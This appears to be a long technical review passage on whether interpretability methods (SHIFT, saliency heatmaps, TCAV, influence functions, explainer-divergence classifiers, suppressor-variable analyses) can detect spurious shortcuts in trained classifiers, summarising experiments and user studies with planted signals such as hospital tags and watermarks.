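Some shortcuts may not belong to any particular word. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the internal features a classifier uses and judges which are irrelevant to the task. Those features are then removed.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few simpler parts. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, then

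$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active it is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one text. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, whereas crowd workers found these features much easier to interpret.

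SHIFT then estimates how much the classifier's loss on an example would change if feature $i$ were set to zero:

$$m(\mathbf{x} \mid f_i = 0) - m(\mathbf{x}) \;\approx\; -\,f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\alpha f_i} d\alpha .$$

Apart from the sign, this is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, applied to a feature instead of a word. The scores depend on the method, the same weakness that the planted-word test exposed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 such features on SST-2. Two gradient-based methods agreed closely with each other but only moderately with a Shapley-based one.

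Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels alone did not indicate whether the classifier was meant to learn profession or gender. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found 67 features with a large effect. For each feature, they examined the passages of ordinary text that most activated it and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant, for example because a feature promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

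The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The original classifier identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases, while its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. After the removal, it identified the profession correctly in 88.5% of cases and matched gender in 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. When the researchers tried the same with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

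These results are strong evidence that the classifier relied on gender through the removed features. They are weaker evidence that SHIFT can discover an unknown shortcut, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset and already knew that gender was the shortcut.

### Whether the professor and nurse task is too easy

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, argues that the task is too simple to show much. Gender appears in these biographies mainly through words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", so deleting those words should work too. The post reports two experiments. One removed only the 10 features from the model's first stage, where each word's representation does not yet reflect its context. The other deleted gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier without an autoencoder. The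 worst group is the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 first-stage features removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Gendered words deleted, new classifier | 93.7% | 89.2% |
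| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Deleting words did as well as SHIFT with retraining. The comparison slightly favors word deletion because the new classifier used the model's activations from an earlier layer. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, its accuracy was 86.5%. Removing only the other 45 features still gave 84% accuracy, but only 58.5% on the worst group, so the features beyond single words also contributed somewhat.

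The choice of professions probably makes the task easier too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* finds that gender is less useful to a classifier when two professions are very different, because the rest of the biography offers strong cues. Professors and nurses do fairly different work, so plenty of evidence remains after gender is removed. Surgeons and physicians, the pair that Wang and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

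A commenter below the post accepts that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but points out that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing which words to delete. This is a fair argument for SHIFT over deletion, but a less persuasive one for SHIFT over word scores, which had ranked nine of the 12 gendered words among the fifty most suspect words in the biographies of surgeons and physicians. To show that internal features justify training an autoencoder, someone would have to use them to find a shortcut that word scores miss.

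Later work has concentrated on removing shortcuts. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark and added Amazon reviews, but a program selects the features using labels for the spurious cue, so nobody has to discover the cue. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies and reports that its method needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT. The reply suggests comparing SHIFT with word deletion on the Amazon reviews next, and concedes that SHIFT might fail wherever deletion fails.

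## Radiographs and dogs: controlled tests with shortcuts the user does not know

The people who judged SHIFT's features knew that gender was the shortcut, and nearly half of the students in the husky experiment named snow before seeing an explanation. Julius Adebayo and his co-authors studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what the model might be relying on.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) began by placing every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, the network named the matching animal 97% of the time.

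They compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that assigns all importance to the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A second, more lenient ideal weights the background by the method's own heatmap of the background alone, so it depends partly on the method being tested. Against this ideal, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, a variant of the gradient, scored 0.075 against the first ideal and 0.98 against the second.

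In the user study, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
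|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, overwhelmingly because of its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judge a model mainly by its predictions, even when they also see heatmaps. This makes shortcuts harder to find, because a model with a shortcut usually predicts correctly on familiar data. The heatmaps were still of some use, since most participants noticed that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. With two of the three methods, its median rating was two points lower than the sound model's. Some participants nevertheless recommended the background model.

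Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that nobody knows the correct heatmap for the bird and dog network. They trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Such a network may use both, so a heatmap that highlights the dog is not necessarily a mistake.

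### Models that certainly rely on the signal

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo and his co-authors, examines shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. Its hypothetical user is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

The researchers used three tasks. The first was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, with 12,282 training images. The second was to grade arthritis on a five-point scale from 5,778 knee X-rays, and the third was to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they planted a signal in the images of a single class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The signal was a text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained both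 a small network and a ResNet-50.

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they checked each network with a counterfactual test. Let $c$ be the signal, $j$ the class that carried it in training, and $\hat y(x)$ the class the network predicts for image $x$. The spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

If a network places 100 hand X-rays outside the "pre-puberty" group, and adding the tag moves 90 of them into it, its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A sound network could still rely on a shortcut other than these three signals.

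### Three measures, and the one that matters

They then compared explanations of flawed and sound networks in three ways. Here, $E_{\text{flawed}}(x)$ is the explanation of a flawed network's output on a clean image $x$, $x_c$ is the same image with the signal, $g$ is an ideal explanation that shows only the signal, and $S$ is the similarity of two explanations.

| Measure | Definition | What a high value means |
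|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E_{\text{flawed}}(x_c),\, g)$ | The explanation points to the signal |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_{\text{flawed}}(x),\, E_{\text{sound}}(x))$ | On clean images, the flawed network looks like a sound one |
| False alarm | $S(E_{\text{sound}}(x_c),\, E_{\text{flawed}}(x_c))$ | On images with the signal, a sound network looks like a flawed one |

The name "cause for concern" is confusing, since a high value means that the user sees no cause for concern.

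Known-signal detection matters least in practice, because an engineer needs an explanation when she doesn't already suspect a shortcut. If she suspects the tag, she can paste it onto some X-rays and see whether the predictions change, without needing a heatmap. The researchers sorted their networks this way.

In that case, she could find the tag in two ways. She could come across an image that has it, ask for an explanation of the class it goes with, and notice that the explanation attributes the class to the tag. If 2% of the images carry the tag and she looks at 20 random ones, there is a 67% chance that none has it. If she sees no tagged image, she has to notice something odd in the explanations of clean images, and the cause-for-concern measure tests whether those explanations show anything odd. Sorting all the heatmaps by machine avoids the sampling problem. In 2026, Delzer and Bender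 knew of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy, other than labelling by hand, for grouping images by such a feature.

### Heatmaps of tags and blur

The table shows results for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues count similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

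| Signal and method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Tag, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Blur, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
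| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps resembled the ideal moderately well or better, including on the dogs (0.71 to 0.88) and the knees (0.47 to 0.76). The stripes gave similar results. The heatmaps did much worse on the blur, with no score above 0.35 in any task. That result is less secure because the appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92, apparently by the same measure, for the hand networks that relied on blur.

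Guided backpropagation was the best method for detecting a known tag but the worst on both other measures. This may be because its heatmaps depend mostly on the image, and so trace a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network uses the tag. In the 2020 experiments, the heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones.

The other methods also raised false alarms. On tagged images, every method's heatmaps for sound networks had a similarity of more than 0.4 to the ideal heatmap that shows only the tag. On the dog images, the gradient's heatmaps were closer to that ideal for sound networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore almost no help in judging whether the network relied on it.

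*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes another kind of test for false alarms, in which the cue appears only after training, for example as a bright pixel in the corner of every test image of one class, or as the word "peach" in 95% of the positive test sentences. The model cannot have learned the correlation, so an explanation that marks the cue as important is suspect. A bright pixel might still affect the output, so it would be worth removing the pixel to check.

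The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can't detect the flaw from heatmaps of images without the tag. But for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the similarity between flawed and sound networks' heatmaps of these images was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. That difference might not alert a user, since heatmaps from two sound networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. The similarity scores can't settle whether it would, and the user study is better evidence.

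### Concept activation vectors

A heatmap shows where a cue is, but a blur or a skin tone has no obvious place. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed asking instead how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as "striped". Their method has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and some random images for comparison.
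2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
4. Measure how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.

If $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and $h_k$ turns those activations into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity on one image is

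$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C .$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for "tag" is (0.6, 0.8). On four hand X-rays, the gradients of the "pre-puberty" score are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1), which gives sensitivities of 2.0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so 0.2 counts as much as 2.0.

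Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they confirmed that stripes matter for "zebra" and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

They also planted a shortcut by writing captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. The networks' accuracy on pictures without captions gave a rough measure of how much each relied on the image or the caption, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. When 50 crowd workers looked at heatmaps instead, they identified which of the two was more important only 52% of the time. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when they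 were wrong as when they were right. Yeh and colleagues got similar results from standard heatmaps in a caption experiment two years later.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used as concepts the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints, along with the planted signals. When they tested the planted signals explicitly, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish flawed networks from sound ones for any of the signals. A user who had not thought of hospital tags would therefore have had no hint that the network relied on one, although the test doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

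ACE, an automatic version of TCAV, could supply the concepts instead. It cuts images into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Even when the user has thought of a concept, its vector can misrepresent it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the linear classifiers used to compute these vectors are often very accurate while relying heavily on features that only occur alongside the concept. For instance, if most of the tagged X-rays came from one scanner, the vector for "tag" might partly represent the scanner.

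### Training examples that make a flawed model look better

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by influence functions. Adebayo and colleagues computed these on a linear model that imitates the network. On 150 test images, the rankings agreed well with those from representer points (rank correlation 0.88) and TracIn (0.76), so the results probably apply to those methods too.

They summarised each ranking by the share of top training images that belong to the test image's own class. On images with a planted signal, this share was higher for flawed networks than for sound ones. This makes sense, because a network that relies on the tag will match a tagged hand to other tagged hands, all of which are in the pre-puberty class. A user might take a high share as a good sign, since pre-puberty hands ought to resemble one another, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can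 give false confidence in a flawed network.

A user who looked at the images themselves might notice that they all have tags, but only if she started from a test image with a tag. On clean images, the rankings did not reveal the flawed networks.

### Two hundred people and a dog-breed classifier

In the 2022 user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other group. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

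| Explanation | Sound model, blind | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, blind | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the signal is unknown. This is right if the aim is to stop a flawed model from being deployed, because a median rating of 3 is neutral.

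However, the explanations did lower blind participants' ratings of the flawed model. The median was 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 with each of the three types of explanation, and all three differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the sound model stayed at 4, so these participants had not become more suspicious of both models. With influential training images, the median for both models was 3. Trust fell more steeply in the husky experiment, where the students also saw two telling mistakes.

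### Labels that force a network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues designed a stricter test of whether a heatmap finds a cue at all, using what they call semi-natural data: real images or texts with altered labels and an added cue. They downloaded 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse. They then reassigned the labels at random and altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The bird in a photograph no longer predicts its label, so a network that does much better than 50% must be using the alteration. Their objection to the bird and dog data therefore doesn't apply here.

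The method also works with less drastic relabelling. If each label stays the same with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r = 0.8$, an accuracy of 95% shows that the network uses the watermark, at least on some images.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of the heatmap falls in the region $F$ that the alteration can affect:

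$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For a network that relies only on the alteration, this share should be close to 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based method) on these 70, and no method consistently placed nearly all its scores in the altered regions. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have placed 40%. Its success depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

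SHAP detected large watermarks better than small ones, although developers most need help with small ones, and no method was reliable on faint alterations. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the alteration, but most heatmaps showed little or no sign of this. The methods were better at explaining "positive" answers caused by a watermark than "negative" answers caused by its absence. Grad-CAM had the same weakness on the sheep without a red square in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

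These findings are more pessimistic than those of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that heatmaps usually reveal a visible signal if the user knows about it. Both groups found diffuse or faint signals difficult to detect. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. SHAP again did best among the methods for explaining a finished network. Sun and colleagues consider both SHAP and Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, reliable for identifying faulty models.

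The relabelling trick works for text too. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention layer learned this rule and was more than 97% accurate. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. In a variant where only the articles in one half of each review mattered, attention to those articles varied widely between equally accurate training runs. The network was an LSTM, so the result may not carry over to the BERT attention scores that Wang and colleagues used to find suspicious words.

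Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real network, developers train one that must use a known cue and check that the chosen method highlights it. This test takes little effort and would rule out some bad methods, but highlighting a watermark is weak evidence that a method would also highlight blur.

### A classifier in place of the user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the user with a classifier trained to predict from one explanation, such as a heatmap, whether the network it explains is flawed or sound. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of networks it has not seen before, so 0.5 is chance level.

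The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from flawed networks, the classifier's average loss in bits is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the explanations of flawed and sound networks are. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The last term is the extra loss from the classifier's imperfections. With a perfect classifier, the divergence could be calculated directly from the loss. Real classifiers were imperfect, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

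They used two collections of images of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a small square, a vertical stripe or noise to images of one class. For each signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The explanations were heatmaps from integrated gradients, influential training examples from a version of TracIn, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. In the table, "clean" images lack the signal and belong to a class that never had it, so they are the least likely to reveal a shortcut.

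| Images and signal | Heatmaps, all | Heatmaps, clean | Influential examples, all | Influential examples, clean | Concepts, all | Concepts, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
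| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, and on 3dshapes the classifier identified flawed networks almost perfectly from heatmaps of clean images. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. This is their own impression, since they did not run a user study, but it fits the results of Adebayo and colleagues.

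They also found a serious weakness in the earlier similarity measures. In a simulated test, they compared ideal heatmaps, which highlight exactly what the network uses, with heatmaps of noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.82 and 0.51, respectively. In Adebayo and colleagues' own check, two random images had a similarity of almost zero, so the measure probably depends a lot on how the heatmaps are scaled. This criticism weakens the similarity figures from 2022, but not the user study, which didn't use them.

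The reply shows that explanations of clean images can carry information about a shortcut, but not that anyone could use this information to find an unknown one. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same signal it then had to detect. The clean images didn't contain that signal, but it wasn't unknown in the way a shortcut would be to an engineer looking for one. A more relevant test would train the classifier on networks that rely on stripes and see whether it recognises one that relies on a tag.

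It is also unclear what the classifier detects. In the simulated test, ideal heatmaps of clean images scored only 0.49, because both kinds of network use the shape there and their ideal heatmaps don't differ. Real heatmaps of such images scored up to 1.00, so they must contain some other trace of the training data, perhaps a slight difference in texture, which could vary from one signal to the next. The classifier also outputs only "flawed" or "sound", so the engineer would still have to find out what the network relies on. If she already knew enough to train 70 networks with the right signal, she could add that signal to a few images and test her own network directly.

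## Proofs and counterexamples: when an importance score misleads

Experiments with planted signals show how explanations behave on particular networks. A model small enough to analyze by hand shows exactly what a score measures, and a proof can cover a whole class of models.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One instrument records $x_1 = z + d$, where $d$ is random noise that averages zero and is independent of $z$, and a second records only the noise, $x_2 = d$. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. The model has to use $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

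For a linear model like this one, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiply each input by its weight. Shapley values do the same if absent inputs take their average value. The table shows two inputs with the same noise.

| Label $z$ | Noise $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model's output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

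The value of $x_2$ is the same in both rows. A reader would still probably conclude that $x_2$ was the evidence for "negative" in the second row, because it has the larger score there and the score's sign matches the negative output.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version, in which both inputs contain noise and the two noises have a correlation of $c$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noises, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

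$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$, the useless-looking input $x_2$ has a weight 2.4 times as large as that of the informative input $x_1$. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give $x_2$ a non-zero score whenever $c$ is not zero. Some methods that use the correlations in the training data avoid this. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which in the first example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. However, it produces one score per feature for the whole dataset, so it can't explain individual predictions.

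It would be a mistake to call $x_2$ a shortcut, because a spurious feature has to correlate with the label and $x_2$ does not. A counterfactual test might seem to suggest otherwise, since changing $x_2$ from 2 to 0 in the second row turns the output from −1 to 1, but this only shows that the model relies on $x_2$. A developer who removed $x_2$ would be left with $x_1$, which is positive in both rows, and would get the second row wrong. The model would become less accurate than $x_1$ alone if the second instrument began to record unrelated noise, because the output would then contain noise from two sources. That failure would come from a changed relation between the two inputs, not from a correlation with the label.

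Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual, so attribution methods give age a score. The example also complicates the counterfactual test. Entering a different age with the same blood pressure changes the prediction, but in a real patient age and blood pressure would change together, and the prediction might stay the same.

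Haufe and colleagues argue that scores can help find spurious features only if a non-zero score implies a statistical association with the label, which the common methods do not guarantee. That association is a property of the data, whereas gradients and Shapley values describe the model. Counting labels, as in the table of Spielberg reviews, is a simpler way to check for it. A rule that every important feature must correlate with the label by itself would also hide some real shortcuts. In the ordered-pair shortcut of Bastings and colleagues, for example, neither invented word correlates with the label if the two orders are equally common.

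It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes simulations in which many methods, including SHAP and LRP, assigned importance to suppressors, but notes that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A watermark can also be a suppressor. If it covers part of a dog, a network may have to subtract it to recognise the dog. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether heatmaps distinguish this use of a watermark from its use as a shortcut.

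The experiment used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, with a pale, translucent logo added near the top of some pictures. Twenty-five small networks were trained on each version, and each network was tested on all three. The table shows average AUCs.

| Training images with a watermark | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with no watermarks |
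|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of dogs, 50% of cats | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated a dog. The second group was trained on just as many watermarks but did equally well with or without them.

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps of every test image with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. If $a_i$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, their measure is

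$$\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i},$$

the average score of a watermark pixel divided by the average score of any pixel. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it receives about 24% of the total.

This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

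Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly follow how striking a feature is and hardly reflect how informative it was in training. A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, supports this. In one training set, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In another, they varied brightness independently of class. With four of the five methods, brighter test images got more of their score from the lightness channel in every training condition.

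Another of their tests makes this result less striking. They repeated the watermark experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that dark pixels had high numbers and light ones low numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but with SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three training conditions. With a baseline of zero, SHAP and integrated gradients multiply by the pixel's value, so part of the result comes from the default baseline, and a different one might reduce it.

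The study also used absolute scores, so a watermark that counted towards "dog" looked the same as one that counted against it. The watermark also affected networks that had never seen one, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87. Its high importance scores in these networks may therefore partly reflect real reliance on it, even though it was not a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues suggest that researchers re-examine earlier successes, including the horse photographs with a source tag. The evidence in that case is stronger than in most. The heatmaps highlighted the tag for only one of the two models, although the two sets of heatmaps used different LRP rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs and confirmed that this model relied on the tag.

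### Scores that follow the prediction

Scores might also track the model's output more closely than its use of the input. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* calls this explanatory inversion and proposes a measure of it with two parts. The first, $R$, is the average correlation between the change in a feature's score and the change in the output when that feature is altered. The second, $F$, is meant to capture faithfulness. If $a_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\Delta_j$ is the change in output when that feature is masked, then for one input

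$$F = \frac{\sum_j a_j |\Delta_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{inversion score} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}} .$$

An inversion score of 0 is meant to be ideal and 1 the worst possible. The researchers compared ordinary test data with data containing a cue that accompanied the answer in testing but not in training, such as the bright corner pixel or the word "peach". The cue raised the score in all 15 combinations of model and explanation method, though only slightly for LIME on text. With SHAP, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.42 for a neural network on numerical data, from 0.46 to 0.63 for an image network and from 0.61 to 0.71 for a small language model.

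The inversion score is questionable. When an experimenter alters a feature that matters, both the output and a good explanation's score for that feature should often change, so a high $R$ can be a good sign. The paper is inconsistent about $R$, since one of its proofs defines it as one minus the correlation. $F$ also depends on the size of the output changes. Suppose a model uses a single feature, masking that feature changes the output by 0.1, and the explanation correctly gives it all the credit. $F$ is then only 0.1, and the inversion score is at least 0.64 even though the explanation is perfect.

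The numerical data provide clearer evidence because the researchers knew which features mattered. The cosine similarity between the scores and the true importances was 0.86 to 0.91 on ordinary data and 0.81 to 0.87 with the misleading cue, so it distorted the explanations modestly. The proposed repair lowers a feature's score if that score is unstable under small changes that don't change the prediction. On average, the repair reduced the rise in the inversion score by 1.8 percentage points, but it made the rise larger in four of the 15 combinations.

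*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still contain nothing the user couldn't learn from the prediction.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods that are both complete and linear. Let $\phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$ for the input $x$, and let $\mu$ be the baseline, which can be one input or a collection of inputs.

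- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

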